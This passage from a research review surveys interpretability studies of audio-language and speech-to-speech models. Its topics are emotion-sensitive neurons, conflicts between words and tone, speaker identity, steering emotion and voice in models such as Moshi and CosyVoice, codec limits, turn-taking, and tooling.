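$$\tilde{h} = h + \beta\,\big((h - m)^\top \hat{d}\,\big)\,\hat{d},$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction from neutral to angry, scaled to length 1, $m$ is the midpoint between the average neutral and average angry activations, and $\beta$ sets the strength. This pushes a clip towards "angry" if its activation is already on the angry side and towards "neutral" otherwise. If accuracy rose on both kinds of clip, that would be good evidence that the model had the information and was giving it too little weight. Billa's erasure of pitch and loudness, which lacked a suitable control, can't settle the matter either.

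### Neurons that respond to one emotion

Switching components off avoids part of this problem, because it tests whether the model needs them. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, did this with individual neurons in the language models of Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Using only recordings that a model had classified correctly, they measured how often each neuron was active for each emotion. They then scored a neuron by how far its favourite emotion stood out:

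$$s_n = P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)}.$$

$P_n^{(1)}$ is the share of positions at which neuron $n$ is active for the emotion that activates it most often, and $P_n^{(2)}$ is the share for the emotion that activates it second most often. For each emotion, the researchers set the top 0.5 percent of neurons to zero and tested the model on new recordings. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across three collections of emotional speech.

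| Model | Matching emotion | Other emotions | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | -13.50 | +1.75 | +0.32 |
| Kimi-Audio | -11.65 | +0.44 | -0.51 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | -14.63 | +0.70 | -0.13 |

Turning off the "anger" neurons damaged the recognition of anger and barely affected other emotions. Strengthening an emotion's neurons raised accuracy on that emotion by 1.94 to 3.35 points, while strengthening random neurons did not help. These results depended on the rule used to score neurons. When Zhao, Schuller and Sisman picked neurons only for being active often during an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 lost about 35 points on matching and other emotions alike.

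However, these neurons may respond to words rather than tone. The recordings came from acted dialogues, the series *Friends* and podcasts, where angry people tend to say angry things. A neuron that detects hostile words would therefore pass the test as well as one that detects a hostile voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three collections as examples of speech whose words and tone broadly agree.

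In a follow-up, *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion neurons separately in podcast speech and in pictures of faces, using Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. The two sets overlapped more for the same emotion than for different ones, and neurons found with faces had emotion-specific effects on speech recognition. Pictures have no pitch or loudness, so at least some of these neurons probably represent the emotion itself, or the act of naming it. A project that starts with tone of voice can therefore end up studying the text backbone. Repeating the deactivation test on matched-content recordings would show how many of the neurons the model needs when the words don't indicate the emotion.

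### When words and tone disagree

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) reviews psychological experiments in which people couldn't fully ignore either a speaker's words or tone of voice, and the tone often influenced them more.

Chen, Guo and colleagues built LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions, to test whether models use tone of voice. It covers neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict, and wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. They tested five models from 2025 that accept audio.

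When the spoken words were neutral, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the right emotion for 34.0 percent of recordings, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. When the prompt also included a written transcript, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent. The transcript added no information to the recording, so the extra text must have made the model rely less on the voice, often leading it to answer "neutral". Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell less, from 29.3 to 25.3 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 34.9 to 41.7 percent.

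The conflict items are less informative than they look, because models scored 36 to 43 percent on these sarcastic television clips and always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 39 percent. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that models labelled most of the clips "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests that they detected sarcasm but didn't identify the specific emotion. No model scored above 22.7 percent on laughs and sighs.

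LISTEN scores only a model's answers, so it can't distinguish a failure to perceive tone from a failure to make enough use of it. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured both perception and use in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*. They used a speech synthesiser to copy actors' emotional delivery onto sentences from Reddit, producing items such as an angry "I appreciate that". In Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, a probe for the emotion in the voice was about 75 percent accurate at the encoder and 67 percent accurate at the last layer of the language model. In Qwen2-Audio, its accuracy fell to 59 percent. The accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of the words rose above 85 percent in the deeper layers.

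The models' answers about the voice were right 42, 43 and 36 percent of the time, 23 to 25 points below the last-layer probes. This supports the view that the models underuse the tone of voice they hear, and it does so without relying on a written cue as the standard. Some gap is normal, because the probes learned from labelled examples and the models had none.

Fine-tuning on these recordings raised the three models' accuracy to between 75 and 78 percent and made the voice's emotion easier to read in most of the deeper layers tested. So the weakness isn't built into the architecture, but the gains hardly carried over to recordings from LISTEN, where Qwen2-Audio improved by 5.5 points and Audio Flamingo 3 by 1.3, while Kimi-Audio got worse by 3.5.

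A written description can override the voice even more thoroughly than spoken words can. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on recordings paired with text that misdescribed the speaker. The models followed the text in 69 to 99 percent of cases when it was wrong about emotion, and in 71 to 99 percent when it was wrong about gender. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe at the adapter identified the speaker's gender with no errors, yet the model followed the false text 95 percent of the time. This is the clearest example of a model not using information it has. Following the text isn't always a fault, though, because a user who describes the speaker in writing is usually more accurate than the model.

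Banerjee and colleagues then asked Qwen2-Audio for free descriptions and, in layers 10 to 21, blocked attention from the words it was generating to the false text. The share of descriptions that repeated a false emotion fell from 100 to 38 percent, and for gender from 100 to 43 percent. The intervention didn't change accuracy when the model had only the text, so it hadn't simply deleted that text. The samples were small, and the true rate for emotion could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 57 percent.

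Banerjee and colleagues also tried copying late activations at the audio positions into earlier layers, a repair that Cho and colleagues had used on conflicts between spoken and written sentences. It had no effect on emotion. On a rebuilt version of Cho and colleagues' own task, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 20.7 to 21.3 percent over 300 items, compared with a gain of 16 points in the original. Banerjee and colleagues had used a different speech synthesiser, so the method may work only with carefully tuned settings. A team shouldn't rely on it until someone reproduces the original result.

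### Actors and multiple-choice questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from performed speech, from prompts that ask about emotion, or from both. That could make the findings narrow.

Actors exaggerate emotions, and they get loud when they play anger. Peng and Nuchged used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected each model's answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the top features for angry versus neutral speech correlated with loudness at up to 0.73 in CREMA-D, but only up to 0.40 in VESUS. A model that mostly measures volume could therefore do well on one collection and poorly on another. The choice of recordings matters a lot even when actors produced both collections. Audio Flamingo 3's recovery was 92 percent on CREMA-D and 43 percent on VESUS.

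The labels are also a weak point, because they usually record the emotion the actor intended. When Chen, Ho and colleagues played 150 of their synthetic clips to three listeners, the majority answer matched the intended emotion only 64.6 percent of the time. This figure is rough, since two of the listeners were on the research team. It still suggests that people would also miss the intended emotion in some of the clips counted as a model's errors, and that a fine-tuned model scoring 78 percent may have learned patterns in the actors' or synthesiser's speech that human listeners don't use.

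Zhao, Sun and colleagues used unscripted podcasts and found that turning off emotion neurons still lowered accuracy on the matching emotion by 5 to 15 points, while turning off random neurons changed it by less than half a point. So the emotion neurons aren't a product of acting. But this result can't separate tone from wording, because podcast speakers don't repeat the same sentence in different moods. Acted pairs avoid that problem but may not reflect natural speech, so a finding that holds in both kinds of recording deserves more confidence than a larger effect in only one.

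Multiple-choice prompts raise a different worry because they tell the model which property matters. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the format can also hide the effect of an intervention, since blocking attention worked in free descriptions but not in multiple choice. In their own results, however, the choice of positions to block seems to matter at least as much as the format. They had first blocked only the final answer position in multiple choice. When they blocked every position after the false text, the share of answers that matched the voice rose from 0 to 53 percent for emotion and from 7 to 72 percent for gender. But accuracy on items without a conflict fell from 100 to 37 percent for emotion and to 80 percent for gender.

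None of these studies tested an ordinary conversation, where someone might say "I am fine" in a sad voice without asking the model to label the emotion. This is the more serious gap, because a model could name the sadness when prompted and still reply "Great!", or fail the multiple-choice question and reply with care. A small team could play pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones, ask nothing about emotion, and check whether the replies differ. They could then patch activations between the two versions to see where the difference arises. This test would be closer to what users need from a speech-to-speech model, and it would also work on audio-language models, since the replies can be in text.

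### Who is speaking?

Recognising a particular person from their voice is harder than recognising their gender. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether audio-language models could tell if two recordings came from the same person. The models did poorly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped, but they still performed worse than conventional speaker-verification systems.

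The encoder may be part of the reason. In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder to distinguish speakers, then trained the language model to compare them. On a standard test, the equal error rate, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 4.37 percent, against 7.01 percent for a baseline method of adapting the model. We would expect this improvement if the original encoder discards some of what makes a voice individual, but the total gain doesn't show how much the encoder contributed. A team could investigate this with the probes that Peng and Nuchged used for emotion, measuring how well speakers can be distinguished at the encoder, at the adapter and in the late layers.

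In conversations with several people, a model also has to match what was said to the speaker's voice. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 887 clips of group conversation and found that the models often judged who was speaking by who would plausibly say something, rather than by voice. Models improved when trained on altered recordings that made such guesses unreliable.

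Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, studied three models, Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and SALMONN. Each recording had six people speaking in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. The description matched the right speaker in only 6 to 16 percent of trials, below the 16.7 percent expected from guessing, partly because many descriptions matched none of the speakers. Das then picked 100 attention heads, under a tenth of the total, and forced them to attend to one speaker's stretch of audio. This raised the share of descriptions that matched that speaker to between 91 and 99 percent.

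Das also found suitable heads without using any audio. He ranked the heads of each model's text backbone, or of a close relative for Qwen2-Audio, on a written version of the task and used the top 100 in the speech model. These heads steered the model to the chosen speaker in 95 percent of trials for Qwen2-Audio, 85 percent for Ultravox and 81 percent for SALMONN, compared with 13, 45 and 15 percent for random sets. Each random figure comes from a single set, and Das found elsewhere that results can vary widely between sets, from 1 to 65 percent across five random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox.

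This supports starting with the backbone, but it concerns finding a passage, not recognising a voice. The six people always spoke one after another, so each speaker occupied one stretch of the recording, and the intervention selected that stretch by its position. A recording in which two people take turns in an irregular order would test voice recognition better. Position would no longer identify the speaker, so a model would have to match the voices to report everything the first speaker said.

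## What can be learned from how a model produces emotion, voice identity and turn-taking?

Besides recognising tone and telling speakers apart, a speech-to-speech model has to produce a voice and a manner of speaking for its reply and decide when to start. An audio-language model does none of these, and few researchers have examined how speech-to-speech models do them. There is more work on text-to-speech (TTS) models, which read a given text aloud. Many recent TTS models are built around a language model that turns text tokens into speech tokens, much like the Talker in a Qwen-Omni model. They are a reasonable substitute for studying how a model shapes a voice, but they don't choose their own words or listen while they speak.

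### What a text model becomes when it learns to speak

The backbone of the TTS model CosyVoice3 began as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text model. It reads text, sometimes with a style instruction, and produces 25 speech tokens a second, which other components turn into sound. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on several of the backbone's 24 layers. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

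A feature counted as an audio feature if at least 80 percent of the 20 positions where it was most active held speech tokens, as a text feature if at most 20 percent did, and as mixed otherwise.

| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 (last) | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

The share of mixed features peaked at 47.3 percent in layer 12 and was still 40.9 percent in layer 14, but by layer 16 audio features made up 76.1 percent. Koriagin and colleagues take this to mean that the earlier layers combine text with sound and that layers 16 to 20 then determine what the speech will sound like.

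The size of the audio share is hard to interpret because speech uses 25 tokens a second and text only three or four, so about seven in every eight positions are speech. A feature that responded equally to speech and text would therefore usually count as an audio feature. The change from layer 14 to layer 16 is better evidence, since the mix of tokens should be the same at both layers.

The last layer may be an exception. Koriagin and colleagues report that its sequences were much shorter than those from other layers and came mostly from the written text. They suggest that the model returns to a text-like format just before output. That would be odd in a model that outputs speech tokens. A simpler explanation is that the sample for this layer contained too little speech.

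The team had Gemini 3.0 Pro label each feature in one sentence, based on its five strongest examples. Gemini then rated how well each label fitted other examples of that feature and unrelated examples. At layer 20, the ratings separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones, where 0.5 is chance.

The audio features may be vaguer than the text features, but they were also harder for Gemini to label. Gemini received text with the exact token marked, but for audio it received a one-second clip in which the relevant token lasted 40 milliseconds. Some audio labels were excellent, including one for the sound /k/ that received a perfect score. Gemini both wrote and judged the labels, so it could also have repeated a mistake and given a wrong label a good score. A team that relies on automatic labels for audio features should at least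 listen to the clips.

### One feature for laughter

Koriagin and colleagues then changed single features at layer 20 while the model was speaking:

$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha\, s_j\, \bar{z}_j.$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation, $\bar{z}_j$ its typical size, $s_j$ the direction of the change (plus or minus 1) and $\alpha$ the strength. Across 40 voices and 10 texts, strengthening one feature raised a classifier's estimated probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Adjusting a second feature moved the probability that the speaker was male from 0.629 to 0.944 in one direction and to 0.063 in the other. Adjusting a third changed the speaking time from 3.96 seconds to 10.57 or 2.75, depending on the direction, and the team reports that the words stayed the same.

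These are large effects, but the team picked its candidates partly by steering with them on a small scale and measuring the sound. The results therefore show that some features control the voice, but not how many features do what their labels say. The SAE also reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. Overall, it captured 82 percent of their variance at layer 20, the lowest of any layer, and it did worse on speech positions than on text.

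How well laughter could be detected at a layer poorly predicted whether steering would work there. Steering succeeded at layer 20, where the best single feature for detecting laughter had an AUC of only 0.695, compared with 0.929 at layer 16. Probes on the full activations were almost perfect from layer 8 onwards, but the laughing and neutral clips came from different collections, so the probes may have detected differences in recording conditions.

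Calling this backbone a text model is therefore misleading. It still has features for written words such as "British" and for years such as 2019, but it also has features that directly change how a voice sounds. The original Qwen2.5-0.5B never received speech tokens, so studying it could not have revealed a feature that responds to them. The direction behind such a feature might still have existed before the speech training. Researchers could test this by adding the laughter direction to the original model and checking whether words such as "haha" become more likely.

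This objection to starting with the backbone is narrower than it may seem. CosyVoice3's backbone generates speech tokens and Moshi's helps to generate them, whereas the Thinker in Qwen3-Omni generates text. We should expect a backbone that generates text to stay closer to the text model it was built from.

### Why did Moshi sound happy when steered towards anger?

Anger may be harder to control than laughter because it is a way of saying almost anything rather than a distinct sound. Kuli built directions for four emotions by comparing 800 recordings of each, from ten speakers, with neutral recordings. He added them at layers 0, 8 and 24 while Moshi spoke 720 fixed sentences with neutral wording. The emotion2vec classifier scored the audio from 0 to 1 for each emotion.

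| Steered towards | Score for that emotion | Same score for real speech | Score for happiness | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.717 | 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.633 | 0.481 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.448 | 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 71.5% |
| No steering | – | – | 0.163 | 24.3% |

Only sadness scored as high as real speech. Steering towards happiness made happiness the top label, but steering towards surprise produced nearly as much happiness, so this is weak evidence that steering can control happiness in particular.

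Kuli's probes could distinguish the emotions at every layer, with 47.0 percent accuracy even at layer 0, so he looked for the problem in the directions themselves. He built each direction from half the speakers and compared it with directions built from the other half. A good anger direction should closely match the other half's anger direction and match the directions for other emotions much less.

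At layer 24, the direction for anger had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with itself across speakers and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. The direction for sadness had a similarity with itself that was 0.58 higher than its similarity with the closest other emotion. So the directions for anger, happiness and surprise were nearly interchangeable, and the one for sadness was distinct.

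A simple decomposition shows how a probe can succeed where these directions fail. Suppose each direction combines a part $c$ that the lively emotions share with a smaller part $u$ of its own:

$$v_{\text{angry}} = c + u_{\text{angry}}, \qquad v_{\text{happy}} = c + u_{\text{happy}}.$$

A probe that separates anger from happiness can use the difference, $u_{\text{angry}} - u_{\text{happy}}$, in which the shared part, $c$, cancels out. Steering adds the whole direction, so most of what it adds is $c$. Kuli tested this by removing some of $c$. With half of it removed, the anger score rose from 0.184 to 0.288 on a subset of 240 sentences, and the happiness score fell from 0.334 to 0.162. With all of it removed, the anger score dropped to 0.016, so angry speech also needs some of it. Surprise got worse when any of it was removed.

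The cosines better explain which emotions were hard to control than what the speech sounded like instead. Surprise was the closest emotion to anger by cosine, but speech steered towards anger scored only 0.084 for surprise. The classifier may label lively synthetic speech as happy.

Pushes of the same size in four random directions left the happiness score between 0.159 and 0.237 and the share of wrong words between 21.3 and 28.7 percent, both close to the results without steering. The size of the push therefore doesn't explain why Moshi sounded happy. But this control doesn't show that the emotion directions carry only emotion, because a random direction will mostly miss whatever the model uses to control any aspect of speech.

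Even the success with sadness calls for some caution. Steering towards it nearly doubled the speaking time and made more than half of the words unrecognisable to Whisper. A classifier may label slow, mumbled speech as sad, and no listeners checked the results. Kuli also left out clips with little speech when scoring steered audio, but not when computing the real-speech score of 0.448. On another set of real sad recordings, with the quiet clips removed, the score was 0.720, higher than the steered result.

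Compressing the model adds more uncertainty. Kuli used an 8-bit copy of Moshi so that it would fit on a laptop graphics card, and 24.3 percent of the words were wrong before any steering. He attributes some of these errors to compression but didn't run the full-precision model, so we don't know how many. Repeating the anger and sadness conditions on the full-precision model would be a small and useful first project.

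### Several features or one direction?

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* that emotion is spread over several features and that a single average direction blurs them together. They studied the text-to-speech model IndexTTS2, using pairs of generated sentences with the same words and speaker but different emotions. The six features they chose for anger were active in every angry sentence and in none of the neutral ones.

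Twenty listeners rated how well the steered speech conveyed the intended emotion, on a scale from 0 to 5. The six chosen features scored 3.22, an ordinary average direction 3.10 and six random features 1.82. The choice of features clearly matters, but the advantage over the average direction is small. It is also less of a contrast than it sounds, because the team strengthened all six features equally at every position. That amounts to

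$$\tilde{x} \approx x + \alpha \sum_{j \in F} d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$ and $F$ is the set of six. The sum is a single fixed direction too. What the SAE adds is a way to inspect its parts. When the team steered with one emotion-related feature alone, for example, it raised the average pitch by 23 hertz and made the voice louder without changing its speed.

The listening test also shows that automatic measures can understate differences that people hear. For anger, a similarity score based on emotion2vec was 0.912 for the chosen features and 0.892 for the random ones, although listeners heard a large difference across the three emotions combined. Kuli's scores come from the same family of classifiers, but he used its emotion labels and a more sensitive form of the similarity score, so they may be less affected. A small listening test would still be well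 worth running.

### Can researchers separate emotion from the speaker?

An emotion direction is less useful if it also changes who seems to be speaking. When Kuli built the directions from the same ten speakers, they looked more alike than when he used different speakers for each emotion. He estimates that shared voices account for about a third of the apparent similarity. Comparisons of emotion directions should therefore use different speakers for each emotion.

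The amount of entanglement varies between parts of the model. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (Wang, Bailey and Dang, 2026) compared CosyVoice2's language model, which writes the speech tokens, with its flow-matching module, which turns them into a spectrogram. The team trained probes to recognise five emotions and tested them on familiar and new speakers.

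| Part of CosyVoice2 | Best accuracy, familiar speakers | Best accuracy, new speakers | Average drop across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 80% | 71% | 8 points |
| Flow-matching module | 89% | 62% | 32 points |

Steering the language model and steering the flow-matching module produced emotion of similar strength on CREMA-D, the collection of acted speech from the previous section. Steering the flow-matching module reduced similarity to the original voice from 0.871 to 0.807, while steering the language model hardly changed it. Control over mixtures of emotions was weak in both cases, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 between intended and measured proportions.

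CosyVoice2's design probably explains much of this, because its flow-matching module, rather than its language model, receives a description of the speaker's voice. Moshi's backbone has to help produce the voice as well as the words, so it may not show the clean separation found in CosyVoice2's language model.

*DUET* (2026) found that emotion and speaker directions were nearly perpendicular in several TTS backbones. This is compatible with Kuli's result, despite the apparent conflict, because *DUET* took its directions from the weights of trained classifiers. A classifier learns to ignore whatever doesn't help with its task, while an average keeps any difference between the groups, including differences of voice.

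*DUET* also reports that, in backbones that generate speech from text alone, activations recorded while the model processed existing speech had a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with activations recorded during generation. Directions found from existing speech may therefore not work during generation. Kuli's directions came from recordings that he wrote into Moshi's output, so making the same comparison in Moshi would help explain why some of them failed.

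Choosing how strongly to steer is another difficulty. In *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026), steering the middle layers gave the best balance between changing the accent and keeping the voice, but steering too strongly drastically changed the speaker's identity.

### Where voice identity enters the model

TTS models can copy a voice from a short reference recording. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, tried to change one copied voice into another inside VoxCPM2. They recorded the activations for speakers A and B at the positions of the reference audio, then added the difference to A's activations while the model was processing its input, before it generated any speech. They counted an attempt as successful if the output voice moved toward B's and ended up closer to B's than to A's.

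This edit switched the voice for all 60 pairs of speakers when made in the first layer of an eight-layer component, but for none when made in the last layer, although a probe there identified the speaker with 97.0 percent accuracy. In the first layer, edits of the same size in other directions or at other positions worked for at most one pair. Listeners agreed with the automatic scores and, in 72.3 percent of trials, chose the switched voice over one edited in an unrelated direction.

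The zero in the last layer follows from how the model is built. Only the final position goes on to the part that generates sound, and after the last layer no other position can influence it, so an edit at the reference positions cannot change the voice. The result two layers earlier is more informative because the edit could still affect the final position through the remaining two layers, but it failed for all 25 pairs the team tested there. By then, the model had presumably already copied what it needed from the reference audio.

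The success in the first layer is also less surprising than it looks. Adding B's activations minus A's to A's activations simply gives B's:

$$h_A + (h_B - h_A) = h_B.$$

The experiment is close to swapping the reference recordings, as in activation patching. It shows where the model gets a speaker's identity, but it doesn't provide a general direction for controlling voices.

A second model, dots.tts, sends a compact description of the speaker, called an x-vector, directly to the component that generates sound, bypassing the backbone. Editing the backbone never produced the target voice, while removing the x-vector cut similarity to the original speaker from 0.849 to 0.006. A team should therefore trace how the voice reaches the output before training any probes. For instance, NVIDIA's VoiceChat gives its separate speech generator a sample of the target voice, so its backbone would be a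 poor place to look for voice identity.

### What survives the codec?

Steering can also fail because the codec can't reproduce the intended sound. Kuli passed real recordings through Moshi's codec tokens and scored the emotion in the output. Angry recordings fell from 0.791 to 0.315 on the anger score, while their "neutral" score rose more than any other, from 0.06 to 0.27. Happy recordings fell only from 0.663 to 0.563 on the happiness score. Steering towards anger reached 56 percent of the possible score when the codec's limit was taken into account, and 25 percent when it wasn't. The figure for surprise was 30 percent either way, so the codec doesn't explain that shortfall. Any team can run this check before steering, and it needs very little computing power.

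Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how codecs store accent. A classifier distinguished American from British accents best using SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, Moshi's codec, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 92 and 89, compared with about 80 for EnCodec and DAC. SpeechTokenizer and Mimi were trained partly to imitate networks that capture the sounds of language, and accent depends heavily on those sounds.

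The next experiment used SAEs to separate which features were active from how strongly they were active. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, scores fell by 7 to 10 points compared with the full codec vectors when the test used only which features were active, and by 19 to 39 points when it used only their strengths. In DAC, the strengths were more informative. A search for accent in Mimi, which is Moshi's codec, should therefore begin with which features are active.

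In a second 2026 paper with the same main title, the team changed selected features in five codecs and used classifiers to judge the resulting speech. Gender was the easiest attribute to change. The classifier labeled altered female voices as male in all five codecs and altered male voices as female in three, with weaker effects in EnCodec and DAC.

Steering age and accent gave less even results. It made older speakers sound younger in every codec, but making young speakers sound older worked well only in SpeechTokenizer, where the estimated age rose from about 33 to 52. Steering shifted accents in both directions between American and British. Shifting a South Asian accent towards an American one worked better than the reverse, and stronger steering often brought no further change. In Mimi, steering random features had smaller effects than steering the chosen ones, most clearly for gender.

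Steering also generally lowered the sound quality and made more words unrecognisable, which suggests that the chosen features carry information besides the trait. Passing speech through a codec can distort the classifiers' estimates even without steering. The age classifier estimated young speakers' average age as 27.8 from the original recordings and 36.7 after the audio passed through EnCodec, so some of the apparent changes in age may be a response to damaged audio. The evidence for steering is most convincing for gender, because the codecs alone barely changed the gender scores.

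### Do two copies of Moshi coordinate their turns?

TTS models can't be used to study turn-taking because they don't take part in conversations. Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, connected two copies of Moshi and had them talk as a patient requesting a medical appointment and an agent. They varied the noise on the line, how readily the models spoke and whether each copy had extra training on similar conversations. This produced 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, or 80 hours.

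The team compared the two copies' activations using centred kernel alignment, the similarity score from the study of safety steering. Similarity peaked at about 0.5 for the same moment in both copies, fell within about two seconds on either side, and levelled off at about 0.25 with longer delays. On a very noisy line it stayed below 0.1. Riera and colleagues liken this to how a speaker's and a listener's brain activity become aligned.

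A simpler mechanism could explain at least part of the peak. Moshi adds its own audio and the other speaker's audio into one vector, so on a clear line both copies process the same two voices at the same time, with the roles reversed. Two similar networks with similar input should have similar activations even if neither is adjusting to the other. Noise would reduce the similarity by making the inputs differ. A good control would be to play a recorded human conversation to two copies and force each to follow one side. If the peak remained, it couldn't be due to coordination, because neither copy could influence the conversation.

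The team also trained probes to predict when a stretch of speech would end, and whether the same speaker would then continue. They used the speaking copy's activations in one test and the listening copy's in another. Both kinds of prediction were better on a clear line than on a noisy one, and remained above chance even when the probe's latest information was 1.92 seconds old.

Riera and colleagues call the results at long delays optimistic. All the conversations started from the same prompt and had a similar rhythm, so a probe could learn when turns usually end. Their probes were also small recurrent networks, which could use their memory to track the time since the last pause. Training the same network on only the pattern of speech and silence would show how much the activations add.

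Human conversations are a harder test. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) used 12 of them, containing 574 backchannels, which are short responses such as "uh-huh" that listeners make while someone else is talking. The team forced PersonaPlex to follow each conversation and trained probes to predict the exact frame in which the next backchannel would begin. The probes did much better after the team fine-tuned the model to produce backchannels, so the training created or strengthened much of the signal the probes used.

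Changing one aspect of a model's timing can evidently make another worse. Listeners rated the fine-tuned model's backchannels 4.37 out of 5, against 4.34 for the human originals and 3.77 for randomly placed ones. But the model also became more likely to take over when a speaker paused, doing so in 63 percent of cases on human recordings, up from 44 percent.

The text backbone may contribute little to these skills. *DualTurn* (2026) compared how well a language model with half a billion parameters and a recurrent network with 8 million predicted turn-taking. Without prior training on two-channel conversations, the two did almost equally well, and the larger model became useful only after that training. A team interested in timing therefore has good reason to start with a full-duplex model rather than the text model it was built from.

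### Missed interruptions and unprompted speech

Two studies of specific failures offer better evidence of cause and effect. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex. While a user was speaking, the middle layers often favoured the words the user was about to say. For example, after "their" in a question about "their pros and cons", they favoured "pro". PersonaPlex has no written transcript of the user, so this suggests that it represents the user's speech partly as words.

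When the model was speaking, its middle layers predicted its own output instead. If a user interrupted, these layers took about 0.6 seconds to switch back. Chang and colleagues tested the effects of this delay with questions that depended on their first word, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" They then added a direction pointing from the speaking state to the listening state for three frames (about a quarter of a second) at the start of the interruption.

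| Model | Correct, no interruption | Correct, interruption | Correct, interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| Moshi | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 10% | 3% | 17% |

Interrupting PersonaPlex reduced the share of its replies that mentioned the first word from 74 to 40 percent, and steering raised it back to 72 percent. This result is stronger than Kuli's on anger because the intervention restored the ability that was missing according to the theory. Raon-SpeechChat is a partial exception because steering made it more accurate than it had been without any interruption. The direction must therefore do something besides undoing the delay.

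The opposite failure is speaking when nobody has said anything. In *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, Nishi (2026) gave Moshi and PersonaPlex five minutes of complete silence after a reply. Moshi started talking again in 30 percent of trials and PersonaPlex in 27.5 percent.

One possible cause is chance. Models pick each token partly at random, so even an unlikely token will eventually come up. If the probability of starting to speak were a constant $p$ in each frame, the chance of speaking within $n$ frames would be

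$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Five minutes is 3,750 frames, so a $p$ of about 1 in 10,500 per frame would be enough to produce Moshi's 30 percent. But Nishi found that in all 23 cases, the probability rose from below 1 in a billion in one frame to at least 96 percent in the next. Since the input was constant silence, the change must have come from the model's own earlier output.

Genuine replies also begin with a sudden jump, so to tell them from unprompted speech, Nishi ran the model a second time with the user's latest speech muted and compared the predictions for the next token. If muting made little difference, the system treated the speech as unprompted and blocked it. With a suitable threshold, this stopped every unprompted start in the held-out trials and preserved nearly all genuine replies. However, Nishi used only one spoken request, and the method could wrongly block a reply that the user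 had asked for earlier, such as a reminder in ten seconds.

The jump is a convenient starting point for interpretability research. It happens within 80 milliseconds, researchers can reproduce it in a downloadable model, and studying it requires no actors and no classifier to score the result. Nishi worked with inputs and output probabilities, so nobody has yet traced which layers or attention heads cause the jump. A small team could do that by patching activations between the frame before the jump and the frame where it occurs.

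## What shared tools and data are missing, and should they be built first?

To trace the jump that makes Moshi start speaking, a researcher would have to stop the model at a chosen 80-millisecond frame, replace some activations and let it continue. For text models, free libraries let researchers make this kind of edit in a few lines of code. The better those libraries work on speech models, the less a small team would have to build for itself.

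### What can the existing libraries do?

They all rely on hooks, which are points in a running model where a researcher's code can read or change a value. The most flexible is nnsight, which works with any model written in PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks, and gives access to the internal values at each step of generation. That should include the speech-generating part of an open PyTorch model. But the examples on its package page use GPT-2, Llama and a toy network, so a speech researcher has to work out which positions hold audio and which moment each one covers.

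*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) builds on nnsight and gives matching parts of different models the same names. Its standard layout has an embedding table, one stack of layers, a final normalisation step and an output matrix. Users can supply their own names for an unusual model, so the Thinker in a Qwen-Omni model would probably fit. Moshi is harder to fit because it has two transformers and the layout has room for one. Dumas's list of tested models includes no audio models.

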